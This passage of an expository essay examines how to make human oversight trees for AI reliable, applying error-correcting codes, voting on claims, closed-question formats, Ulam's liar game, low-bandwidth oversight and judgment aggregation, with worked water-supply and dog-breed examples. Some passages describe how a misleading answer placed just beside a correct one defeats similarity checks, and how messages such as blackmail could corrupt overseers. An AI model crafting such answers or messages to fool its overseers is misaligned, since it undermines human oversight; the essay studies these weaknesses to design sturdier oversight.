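λ depends on what the overseer does with a subanswer. Multiplying 150 litres by 40,000 residents passes on any percentage error in full, so λ is 1. Deciding whether the reservoir will last can pass on none of the error, since 150 and 160 litres both lead to "yes". That decision resets the error to zero, as a decoder does, because there is no answer between "yes" and "no". This works only when the estimate is not too close to the limit of about 194 litres.

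### Why there has to be a gap

If a row of estimates rises from 150 litres to 250 in steps of 0.1, a rule that gives "yes" for the first and "no" for the last must switch verdicts between some pair of neighbours. A difference of 0.1 litres then decides what the town does. The same argument applies to any row of answers that leads in tiny steps from right to subtly wrong, and a better rule can only move the boundary. Adding a third verdict, such as "unsure", helps somewhat because no tiny step then leads straight from "yes" to "no", but there is still a boundary on each side of "unsure".

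Engineers met this difficulty in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system votes on their outputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that nothing can guarantee consistent results if the programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision. One program might calculate a town's use as 194.4 litres and another as 194.5 because they round at different steps. If the limit lies between the two figures, the programs give opposite answers, although neither contains a mistake. The textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* treats this as a fundamental limitation of voting as a way to detect errors.

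A code also has boundaries, where flipping one more bit can change which codeword is nearest. But the sender uses only codewords, which sit in the middle of their regions, so a small amount of damage never reaches a boundary. Overseers who write prose aren't restricted in this way, so their answers can fall right beside a boundary. Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this by writing a wrong answer that is as close as possible to a right one.

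If every harmful answer lay more than 3r from the good one, the smallest-ball rule could never return a harmful answer. If there were also a list of admissible answers, spaced widely enough, a program could remove the remaining error by replacing the result with the nearest answer on the list. Whether prose has such a gap depends on how much a small change of fact increases the distance between two answers.

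### False copies and faithful rewrites

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested this with more than 83,000 short texts, including encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and stories. A language model rewrote each text in a different style without changing the facts, and also made a near-copy with one fact altered. In one near-copy, an abstract about particles moving outside a magnesium surface became one about a beryllium surface.

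A small embedding model with 80 million parameters gave the originals an average similarity of 0.992 to the false copies and 0.827 to the faithful rewrites, which correspond to angles of about 7 and 34 degrees. The false copy was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was in 99.58 percent of 8,327 test cases. If r has to be 34 degrees to include different wordings of a good answer, the guarantee would exclude false answers only if they were more than 102 degrees away.

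A false copy can even win outright. Suppose the same 20 good wordings are 0.17 apart, about the average distance that Adeola measured for a rewrite. The bad answer copies one of them but changes a single fact, so it is 0.01 from that wording and 0.17 from the others. The bad answer then has the lowest average distance, by a very small margin, because more overseers gave it than gave any single good wording. Exact matching fails in the same way, and similarity scores were supposed to prevent that failure.

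Length explains part of Adeola's result. The rewrites averaged 574 words, against 116 for the originals, and longer rewrites scored lower. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown least, false copies scored 0.12 higher than the rewrites on average. The test covered only one small model, and nobody checked by hand whether the rewrites were faithful.

The test is also hard by design, since overseers who work separately seldom produce texts that differ in only one fact. Wrong solutions to a mathematics problem often differ from right ones in many lines, which may explain why embeddings helped Ontalvilla and colleagues but failed here. Similarity scores are better at finding answers that diverge widely than answers with a single wrong word. The single word may matter more in an answer tree, where one wrong figure can reverse the conclusion.

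Training on such examples helped only partly. After Adeola retrained the model to prefer faithful rewrites, it preferred them in 29 percent of cases, up from 0.4 percent. But it also penalised texts that left something out, even when everything they contained was true. Retraining also reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the model's vectors to tell entailment from contradiction, from 87 to 70 percent.

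Similarity scores also handle negation poorly. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), an embedding model gives a sentence a similarity of 0.95 to its own negation and 0.89 to a sentence that should match it. Most of the general-purpose models in that comparison failed the same example. *Sentence Smith* (2025) made controlled edits to sentences and found that negations accounted for about 29 percent of the models' confusions, while replacing a word with a more general one accounted for about 9 percent. Results varied widely between models. An older one, sentence-t5-large, did best on every kind of edit, while a model that led its size class on a popular general ranking came twentieth.

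The vectors may contain information that the similarity score doesn't use. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that compare captions with images and found that adding "not" moves a caption's vector in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31 percent of its length. A similarity score combines this shift with everything else the two texts share, so one reversed word has little effect on the total. A comparison trained to detect contradictions could make better use of the shift, though it would have to judge the answers' claims as well as their closeness.

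## Restricting human answers to a fixed format

A program needs equivalence tests and similarity scores only because overseers answer in prose. A form could offer them a list of permitted replies, such as "yes" and "no", or a few ranges for the number of litres a resident uses in a day. The program would then only have to compare ticked boxes to tell whether two replies are the same. MAKER's set format for moves in the Towers of Hanoi similarly made a language model's answers easy to compare.

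A closed list provides a finite set of answers and an exact test of whether two answers are the same, but it doesn't put any distance between different answers. If an overseer ticks "no" by mistake, "no" is still a valid reply, so a single form is a code with minimum distance 1 and can't reveal any errors. Asking for more replies than necessary adds distance, because only some combinations of replies are consistent. The simplest way is to ask three overseers the same question, since their replies should be identical. The overseers can also answer different questions whose correct answers are related.

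The extra replies should come from different people, because one person would repeat a mistaken belief in every reply.

### Questions that form a code

In *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory*, Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2013) designed related questions for crowd workers, who do small tasks online for low pay and often make mistakes. In their example, a photo shows a Pekingese, a Mastiff, a Maltese or a Saluki. Many people can't name these breeds, but they can see whether a dog is small and whether it has a snub nose. A Pekingese is small and snub-nosed, a Mastiff only snub-nosed, a Maltese only small, and a Saluki neither.

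Two workers, one for each question, are therefore enough to identify the breed if both are right. If one is wrong, the program gets a different breed and no warning. Three more workers make it possible to correct one wrong answer. Two of them repeat the questions about size and nose. The fifth looks at pictures of a Pekingese and a Saluki and says whether the dog belongs to either breed. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the right answers are:

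| Breed | Small? | Snub nose? | Small? | Snub nose? | Pekingese or Saluki? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pekingese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mastiff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saluki | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Vempaty and colleagues call such a table a code matrix. Each column is one worker's question, and each row is the codeword for one breed. Any two rows of this table differ in at least three places.

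Suppose the dog is a Maltese, and the fourth worker wrongly calls its nose snub. The program receives 10110, which differs from the Maltese row in one place, the Pekingese row in two, the Mastiff row in three and the Saluki row in four, so it picks Maltese. A missing answer counts equally against every row, and with a minimum distance of 3 the program can still find the right breed when two answers are missing.

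Four workers would not be enough. Each of the four breeds would need its own row and the four strings one change away from it, which makes 20 strings, but four yes-or-no answers can form only 16. Asking each of the two original questions three times would take six workers, one more than the code needs. The saving grows with the number of breeds. If four features distinguish 16 breeds, asking about each feature three times takes twelve workers, while the Hamming (7,4) code takes seven. Three of the seven would have to say whether the dog has an odd number of three given features. They could tell from the photo, but judging three features makes a mistake about three times as likely as judging one.

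The check questions also have to make sense to people. Biologists have written identification keys that divide animals by visible features, and a program can take its questions from those. No such key exists for the town's choice between rationing, a new well, a pipeline and doing nothing. An overseer would have to work out the best plan before saying whether it is either rationing or a pipeline.

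The code can fail when a photo is misleading. If the Maltese faces the camera and both workers who judge its nose call it snub, the program receives 11110 and picks Pekingese. Vempaty and colleagues also modelled workers who share sources of information, and found that the code's advantage over majority voting shrank as the workers' answers became more dependent on one another.

In simulations with independent workers, the code did slightly better than majority voting for ten workers and four classes, and the gap was generally larger for bigger problems. The choice of questions also mattered, since a random matrix did much worse than a good one when most workers were reliable.

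They then tried the method on ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Ten workers had rated each of 100 texts for an emotion on a scale from 0 to 100. Vempaty and colleagues divided the scale into eight equal ranges and measured how often each method picked a range that didn't contain the reference rating.

| Emotion | Code, percent wrong | Majority vote, percent wrong |
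|---|---|---|
| Anger | 31 | 31 |
| Disgust | 26 | 20 |
| Fear | 32 | 30 |
| Joy | 45 | 47 |
| Sadness | 37 | 39 |
| Surprise | 59 | 63 |

The code did better on three emotions and worse on two, and both methods averaged 38 percent. This is weak evidence for or against the full method, because no worker answered a yes-or-no question. The researchers converted the ratings afterwards, so they could not test whether simpler questions lead to better answers.

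Converting the ratings can also create disagreement. Ratings of 49 and 51 are almost the same, but they fall in the fourth and fifth ranges. If the program numbers the ranges in binary from 000 to 111, those two ranges are 011 and 100, which differ in every bit.

### Twenty questions with a liar

A code matrix fixes all the questions in advance. An overseer who sees each answer before choosing the next question has more freedom, and mathematicians have studied how much this helps through a version of twenty questions. One player thinks of a number from 1 to n, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to k times, and for error correction an honest mistake counts as a lie. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed this game independently.

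With one lie allowed, a counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of questions, q. For each number, the first player can answer truthfully throughout or lie on any one of the q questions, which makes q + 1 possible lists of answers. No list may fit two different numbers, or the second player could not tell them apart. There are only 2^q lists of yes and no, so

n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

Andrzej Pelc proved that when n is even, the smallest q satisfying this inequality is always enough. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof for many values of n. With one lie allowed, four possibilities take five questions instead of two, sixteen take seven instead of four, and a million take 25 instead of 20.

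*Sequential Multi-Class Labeling in Crowdsourcing* (Kang and Tay, 2017) works through a game with four possibilities and one lie. In this version, the possibilities are the four dog breeds, the dog is a Pekingese, and the first answer is a lie. The table shows, for each breed, how many of the answers so far would be lies if the dog were that breed. A count of two rules out a breed.

| Question | Answer | Pekingese | Mastiff | Maltese | Saluki |
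|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a snub nose? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it small? | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it a Pekingese? | Yes | 1 | out | 1 | 2 |
| Is it a Pekingese, not a Maltese? | Yes | 1 | out | 2 | out |

After the third answer, two breeds remain, and each is possible only if the player has already lied once, so the fourth answer must be true. This game ends after four questions, though other sequences of answers need a fifth.

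When more lies are allowed, up to k in total, the simplest method is to ask every question 2k + 1 times and take the majority answer. For a million possibilities and three lies, this takes 140 questions. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, credit Ronald Rivest and colleagues with showing that about log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n questions are enough for n possibilities, which is about 33 in this example.

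Such a large saving is possible because a lie affects the answers that follow it. Suppose each resident uses 150 litres of water a day, and an overseer looks for the figure by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 400. Someone wrongly says that it is above 200. The overseer then asks whether it is above 300, above 250 and above 225, and the truthful answer is no every time. A long run of identical answers would be unlikely if the figure lay between 200 and 400. Dagan and colleagues treat such a run as a warning sign, and their method goes back to the suspicious question, asks it 2k + 1 times and continues from the majority answer.

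The number of lies can also grow with the number of questions. If the second player has to fix all the questions in advance, they can still find the number as long as no more than a quarter of the answers are lies. If each question can depend on earlier answers, they can tolerate any fraction below a third. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) traces the limit of one third to Elwyn Berlekamp's 1964 thesis, which studied the same problem as a code whose sender learns what the receiver has received. The paper proves that a fixed number of batches of questions is enough for any fraction below a third, although fractions closer to a third take more batches. Batching would be useful in an answer tree because the overseers in a batch can work at the same time.

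Kang and Tay applied the idea to crowds. They used a code matrix to split a multiple-choice question, such as whether a dog's ears are drop, erect or half-erect, into yes-or-no questions for a group of workers. Each group's result determined the next group's question. In simulations, this method outperformed a code matrix with fixed questions.

The number of mistakes people make has no fixed limit, and their mistakes can depend on the order of the questions. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment that used yes-or-no questions to find a family's income. One version asked whether the income was more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on up to $25,000, and stopped at the first no. Another version started at $25,000 and went down until the first yes. In the first version, 37.5 percent of people reported an income of at least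 $15,000, compared with 63.7 percent in the second. A single wrong no in the first version, or a single wrong yes in the second, would end the questions too soon and shift the result in the direction of this gap. Neither version included a later question that could have exposed the mistake.

### Overseers who read only a few words

Christiano has suggested limiting what overseers read as well as what they write. He was concerned more with messages that could corrupt the reader, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, than with ordinary mistakes. A corrupted overseer could send similar messages to others, and a larger tree gives such messages more chances to appear.

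In low-bandwidth oversight, every question and answer an overseer sees belongs to a finite set. Overseers can pass longer material to each other without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. These sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English by one conversion, and about 5 and 18 words by Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter.

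With so few possible inputs, a lookup table could in principle replace the human. For each input, the table would list the subquestions to ask and give simple computer code for combining the replies. At a minute per entry, checking 10⁸ entries would take about 800 years of one person's working time, which a large team could manage, but no team could check 10³⁰. People could also work from a manual that explains how to handle any permitted input, just as a translator can handle any ten-word sentence without a list of all of them.

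Replacing people with a table eliminates careless errors, but the errors that remain are all systematic, so voting can't correct them. However, researchers can look for these errors before anyone relies on the tree. They can test the inputs most likely to mislead and correct the table's entries one at a time. They can't do this for overseers who read free text, because no one can list every text an overseer might receive.

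The set of allowed answers is finite, but it still has no gap between its members, so changing one word can produce another allowed answer. "Residents may drink the water after boiling it" and the same sentence with "before" both fit within ten words. The table's makers could add some protection by listing misspelled versions of each question with the same subquestions as the correct version, which is nearest-codeword decoding written out entry by entry. A person with a manual has an advantage over a table because they would notice most misspellings without these extra entries.

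Seeing small pieces may be enough for some tasks that seem to require seeing the whole. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters argue to a judge about what a picture shows. One might argue that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and support this by claiming that two lines at the edge of the left ear meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The claims get narrower until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, and the judge may look at that pixel only at that point. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily.

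The main objection is that some human abilities work only on larger inputs. Someone who learned to translate by reading whole sentences can't apply all of that skill to a few words at a time. A scientist may need to keep an entire hypothesis in mind to see what is wrong with it. Christiano accepts that low-bandwidth overseers would do some tasks worse than an ordinary person. He argues that the tree could treat a human translator as an outside source and work out how to use the translations safely. It could also learn from data what the translator learned from experience. He thinks explicit reasoning can reach the same conclusions as intuition, but more slowly.

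Critics doubt that every problem can be divided this way. If a scientist needs a week to absorb what others have found, and a new scientist takes over every week, nobody makes progress. Dividing the knowledge among many people would solve this only if each could work on a small part without understanding the rest. Christiano regards this as an open question.

The restriction also weakens one of the original reasons for using people. Supporters hoped overseers would contribute common sense that nobody had to write down and notice problems the designers had not foreseen. A lookup table contains only what its makers thought to include, so they have to solve many difficult problems before the tree can start.

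### What people say when there is no list

Survey researchers have long compared closed questions, which offer a list of answers, with open ones, which people answer in their own words. Kalton and Schuman describe a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five options, and others answered freely.

| Preference | Chosen from the card (percent) | Given freely (percent) |
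|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1 | 21.3 |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2 | 1.8 |
| High income | 12.4 | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2 | almost the same |
| Short hours and free time | 3.0 | somewhat lower |
| Something else | about 1 | nearly 60 |

The free answers included pleasant work, good conditions and satisfaction with the job, each given by about 15 to 17 percent of people. The closest match to "accomplishment", which the researchers called "stimulating work", was still the most common free answer, but "accomplishment" had a clear majority only among people who had seen the card. In an answer tree, the list of options could similarly produce a large majority for one option.

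Schuman and Presser suspected they had chosen poor options, so they wrote a new list based on the free answers. The new list covered only 58 percent of the free answers in the next two experiments, and the two forms of the question still gave different results.

Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. An open question also leaves people to guess what kind of answer the researcher wants. If no interviewer is there to clarify this, they may answer incoherently or not at all, according to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025).

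Later surveys have found the same difference. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 American presidential election that asked which issue had mattered most to people's vote. The economy was the choice of 58 percent when interviewers read out five issues, but only 35 percent named it when they read out none. The University of Vienna's *New Publication in Journal of Survey Statistics and Methodology* summarises a 2025 study of trust in government by Bernhard-Harrer and Pfaff, which also found significant differences between open and closed answers.

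A list of fixed answers can also lead people with no opinion to pick one. Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have known of, and 30 percent of people gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as an option, this fell to 10 percent or less. Overseers should have the same option, because a missing answer does less harm to a code than a wrong one.

Formats affect language models too. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the method used to get models to answer closed survey questions significantly changed their answers. It cites earlier findings that a model's most probable first token often doesn't match the answer it gives when it can write freely, that format instructions can change which option it picks, and that such instructions made models worse at mathematical reasoning. Letting a model reason freely and restricting only its final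 reply may prevent some of this decline.

### When the right answer is not on the list

A closed list fails most seriously when it omits the correct answer. Suppose the photo shows a pug, which is small and snub-nosed. All five workers answer correctly, and the fifth says the dog is neither a Pekingese nor a Saluki. The program receives 11110, treats the last answer as a mistake and picks Pekingese. A dachshund is small and long-nosed, so correct answers give 10100, which exactly matches the row for a Maltese.

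The program could use the distance between rows to detect errors instead of correcting them, and reject any string that isn't a row. It would then reject the pug but still accept the dachshund as a Maltese. It would also reject every real Maltese that one worker made a mistake about.

More votes don't help, because the right answer can't receive any.

In an answer tree, the overseer who asks a question would normally have to list the possible answers before knowing which is right. This is easy for "Is the well contaminated?" but harder for "Why is the reservoir losing water?" An overseer who suspects a leak or evaporation would list those and might not think of theft. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) recommends open questions when nobody knows the full range of possible answers.

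Adding "other" to the list helps little because people seldom choose it. In the 2008 poll, respondents who heard the five issues were free to name a different one, but only 8 percent did. Among those who heard no list, 43 percent named an issue outside the five.

Overseers who tick "other" may also mean different things by it. Their ticks match even if one means theft and another means a faulty meter. If "other" wins the vote, the overseer above learns only that the list was inadequate. If the form has a space for an explanation, the program has to compare free text again. It does this for fewer questions than before, but they are the ones whose answers the asker did not expect.

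"Other" is more useful as a sign that the list needs better options. Pew Research Center notes that researchers sometimes ask an open question in a pilot study, then turn the most common answers into options for the main survey. People still have to group the pilot answers by meaning, but only once, and every later answer can use exact matching. This is worth the effort in a survey that puts one question to thousands of people, but most questions in an answer tree would go to only a few overseers and might never come up again.

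## Splitting an answer into claims and voting on each

Two overseers who each write a page will almost never agree on the whole page, but they may agree on most of the points in it. In the earlier example of ten points worth making, where each overseer includes each point with probability 0.8, two complete answers match about 2 percent of the time. If nine overseers answer and a program takes a majority vote on each point separately, each point gets a majority 98 percent of the time, and all ten do 82 percent of the time.

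The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the claims from each answer.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "It is contaminated" becomes "The north well is contaminated".
3. Match claims that say the same thing in different answers.
4. Count how many answers contain each claim, and keep those that reach a threshold.
5. Combine the surviving claims into a new answer.

The first two steps come from automatic fact-checking. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A model checks each fact against a source, and the text's score is the share of facts that the source supports. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) credits FActScore with pioneering this approach but notes that a short answer can score well by claiming very little.

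*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) compares claims across several answers to the same question. It groups claims by the similarity of their embeddings and keeps the longest sentence in each group. Both choices save computation, but embeddings often place a sentence close to its own negation, and the longest sentence is the most likely to contain a detail that no other answer supports.

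### No unique way to divide a text

Liu and colleagues give the example of a two-sentence passage about France. The first sentence says the country is in Europe, and the second says its population in 2026 is 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. An extraction system called RefChecker splits this passage into four claims, with separate claims for the population, the year and the exclusion. Another system, VeriScore, produces two claims and keeps the second sentence whole. If only the year is wrong, the passage scores 75 percent with RefChecker and 50 percent with VeriScore.

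The number of claims also varies by extractor in larger samples. From 200 long answers by GPT-4, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore 10,686. In *Peerify* (2026), a study of claims in peer reviews, one extractor found 739 claims, another 923 and a third 2,464. Some systems also use different splitting rules for different types of text. In *MedSNIP* (2026), a sentence listing three side effects of a drug becomes three claims in consumer health answers, while a sentence in a clinical case normally stays whole.

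How an answer is split determines how much support a claim appears to have in a vote. If two overseers give the same population for France but for different years, they agree on one claim and disagree on another if the sentence is split, but disagree on the whole sentence if it is not. Splitting finely also produces trivial claims that everyone agrees on, such as "The town has a reservoir". *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that such claims can inflate a factuality score, and they could also make a set of answers look more unanimous than it is.

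Extraction is usually faithful to the text, though. Two researchers checked 410 claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found one that misstated its source and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. In *VetScore* (2026), a check of 120 text segments found problems in 11, mostly minor. Correcting them changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, and the average score over all 120 by only 0.006. Voting also requires that two paraphrases of the same answer yield the same claims, which neither check measured.

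### Claims that lose their context

Suppose one overseer writes that residents use 150 litres a day in winter, and another writes that they use 210 in summer. Both may be right. But if the extractor puts the season in a separate claim, the program treats the two answers as contradictory claims about daily use.

Keeping more context can also introduce errors. When Liu and colleagues had two language models judge the claims from the GPT-4 answers, VeriScore's claims made sense alone most often, at 97 to 98 percent. But 3 to 4 percent of its claims went beyond what the text said or changed its meaning, compared with 7 to 9 percent of RefChecker's bare fragments. A manual inspection suggested that VeriScore sometimes added context that wasn't there.

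Dividing a claim differently can change the verdict even when the evidence stays the same. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested three small models on FEVER, a collection of short factual claims with evidence for or against each. One method judged each claim whole, a second split it into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and a third split it into as many facts as it contained. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

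| Model | Whole claim | Fixed slots | Variable number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 64.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7 | 69.0 | 88.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7 | 61.1 | 93.3 |

The slots did badly because short claims don't fill them well and because the model judged each slot without the rest of the claim. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 61.1 to 78.7 percent. Across all cases where slots had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half the loss. An answer tree could use a similar step in which someone reads the whole reassembled answer, but that reader would be another overseer who can make mistakes.

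Splitting a claim into parts doesn't always help, even when the split is good. Liu and colleagues tested a much larger model on short claims that came with their evidence. It scored 86.2 out of 100 when it judged the claims whole and between 81.1 and 85.9 when it split them first. Splitting lowered the score mainly because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. If a true claim has five parts and the model has a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each, it rejects the claim almost 10 percent of the time. Faulty labels in the test data also caused some of the gap.

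### Claims that only one overseer makes

Counting mentions treats every omission as a vote against the claim, but an overseer may omit a claim because they never thought of it or considered it too obvious to mention.

Suppose the reservoir is losing water because of theft, and one overseer in five would think of that. Among nine overseers, at least one mentions theft 87 percent of the time, but a majority does only 2 percent of the time. Accepting any claim with at least one mention would keep the theft claim, but it would also keep every mistake that any single overseer makes. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) treats small groups of claims as unreliable, on the hypothesis that claims a model repeats often are more factual than those it rarely produces. That is reasonable for a celebrity's date of birth but a poor rule for a diagnosis that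 takes unusual insight, which is the kind of contribution an answer tree most needs from its overseers.

*RELIC* (2023) suggests a way to collect better votes. It turns each claim into a question and looks for the answer in the other texts, to separate texts that contradict the claim from those that don't address it. With an answer tree, we could go further and ask the overseers who didn't mention a claim about it directly, for example "Could theft explain the loss?", so that each of them casts an actual vote. But this requires another round of questions for every rare claim, and people may be more likely to endorse a specific possibility when asked about it than to raise it themselves.

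### Voting on corrections to a sentence

Grammar correction avoids most of these problems. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) wanted to stop language models from rewriting sentences that needed only a small repair. They asked a model for eight corrected versions of each sentence. A program compared each version with the original, listed the edits and kept those that appeared in enough versions. They chose the threshold for each dataset using separate examples.

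In one case, the original contained "when the semester start". The model's most probable output changed "start" to "starts", but also made several unnecessary changes and added irrelevant text at the end. With a threshold of seven votes out of eight, only the change to "starts" remained.

All the versions start from the same sentence, so each edit has a definite place and replacement, and a program can match edits exactly. A version without an edit counts as a vote to keep the original words. With an ordinary question, overseers have no shared text to start from.

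The method worked best where sentences needed few corrections. On web text with few errors, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 22.9 to 36.9. The scores run from 0 to 100 and count wrong edits more heavily than missed ones. The share of the model's edits that were right rose from 20 to 38 percent, while the share of needed edits it found fell from 62 to 33 percent. On German learners' essays, which needed many more corrections, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.5 to 48.7. But scores improved on Czech texts, which also needed many corrections. In the three English collections Goto and colleagues examined, edits that appeared in more versions were generally more likely to be right.

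Voting on edits also beat minimum Bayes risk decoding in most of the tests. Minimum Bayes risk decoding has to choose one of the eight versions, so if every version contains an unnecessary change, the result does too. Voting on edits can build a new version with no unnecessary changes.

Combining edits from several versions into a new one can fail because the edits may depend on each other. Suppose four versions correct "The dog bark" to "The dogs bark" and four correct it to "The dog barks". With a threshold of four votes, both edits are kept and the result is "The dogs barks", while with a threshold of five, neither is kept and the original mistake remains.

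### What logic adds

The same thing can happen with recommendations. One overseer wants only a new well, another wants only a pipeline, and a third wants only rationing. Each measure loses by two votes to one, so the reassembled answer recommends doing nothing, although all three overseers wanted to act.

The program could notice the problem if it knew that the claims are connected. Connections between claims rule out some combinations of answers, and the combinations that remain are a code. Take the claims p, "The north well is contaminated", and q, "The south well is contaminated". A third claim can be either "both are" or "exactly one is". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the consistent answers are:

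| North well (p) | South well (q) | Both (p and q) | Exactly one of p, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the third question is about both wells, the codewords are 111, 100, 010 and 000. The last two differ in one place, so the minimum distance is 1 and some single errors go undetected. Each codeword has three possible single errors, and eight of these twelve lead to an inconsistent set, which the code detects. The other four turn 000 into 100 or 010, or the reverse.

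If the third question is whether exactly one well is contaminated, the codewords are 110, 101, 011 and 000. Each contains an even number of ones, so any single error makes the number odd. The minimum distance is 2, which is enough to detect one error but not to correct it. If the program receives 111, any of the three answers could be the wrong one.

Logically unrelated claims offer no such protection. Twenty of them have 2²⁰ possible combinations of yes and no, all of them consistent.

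### The discursive dilemma

Three overseers can each be consistent and still produce an inconsistent majority. Suppose we ask them whether the north well is contaminated, whether the south well is, and whether both are. Their answers are 111, 100 and 010, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Two of them say the north well is contaminated, two say the south well is, and two say the wells aren't both contaminated, so the majority answer is the inconsistent 110.

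Legal scholars know this pattern from courts with several judges. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points and the other two each accept a different one, so a majority accepts each point but a majority also rejects liability. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the modern discussion to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's work in 1986, with earlier versions from 1952 and 1922. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

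They also proved that other voting rules have the same difficulty. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". It concerns rules that meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule accepts every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own set is rational.
- *Anonymity.* The result doesn't depend on which person holds which set of judgments.
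- *Systematicity.* The result for each claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No such rule always gives a rational result. List and Pettit call a result rational if the group accepts either each claim or its negation, but not both, and accepts every claim on the list that follows from the others it accepts.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. For example, it can let one person decide, which gives up anonymity. It can also avoid the problem if its members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the middle person on every claim, so the majority's views are consistent because that person's are.

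The most useful escape for an answer tree is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results, which gives up systematicity. A tree does this if it takes a vote on each subquestion and the overseer above combines the winning answers. Suppose each of three overseers independently has a 10 percent chance of erring on each premise, then reasons correctly from its answers. If both wells are contaminated, voting on the premises gives the wrong conclusion 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for voting on the conclusion. If neither well is contaminated, voting on the conclusion is slightly better, but both methods are wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

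Overseers can vote on premises only if they agree on what the premises are. With prose answers, two people can reach the same recommendation for different reasons, and it is possible that neither person's reasons get a majority.

### The nearest consistent set

A decoder would replace the majority 110 with the nearest codeword. But the codewords 111, 100 and 010 are each one change away, so no single one is nearest.

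*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines a related rule, the distance-based procedure, which chooses the consistent set with the smallest total Hamming distance to the individual sets. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding again, except that the result can be any consistent set, even one that nobody gave. The procedure also lacks systematicity, since the votes on one claim can affect the result on another.

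For the three overseers, 111, 100 and 010 each have a total distance of 4, and 000 has 5, so the rule returns a three-way tie. More votes can break the tie. If three overseers answer 111, two answer 100 and two answer 010, the majority is still 110, but the totals are 8 for 111, 10 each for 100 and 010, and 13 for 000. The rule picks 111 because the totals reflect the size of each majority.

The choice of distance also matters. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes the drastic distance, which depends only on whether two sets are identical. Minimising it amounts to an ordinary vote on complete sets, which works poorly when answers rarely match in full.

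Extra questions can increase the distance between consistent sets of answers. Suppose two overseers are asked whether the north well is contaminated, two whether the south well is, and a fifth whether exactly one of the wells is. The minimum distance is then 3, so the program can correct any single wrong answer, as it could with the five questions about dog breeds.

The questions have to go to different people, as with the dog breeds. If one overseer answered all five and wrongly believed the north well is clean, they would get three wrong and still produce a codeword.

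When each overseer answers every question, the choice of questions can decide the verdict. Suppose one overseer thinks both wells are contaminated, one thinks only the north well is, and one thinks only the south well is. With the five questions above, the majority answers yes to everything. This is one change from the codeword for "both" and two from the codewords for "only north" and "only south", so the verdict is that both wells are contaminated. If the program instead uses one question about each well and three about "both", the majority answers are 11000. This is three changes from "both" and one from each of the other two, so the verdict is that only one well is contaminated, with a tie over which one.

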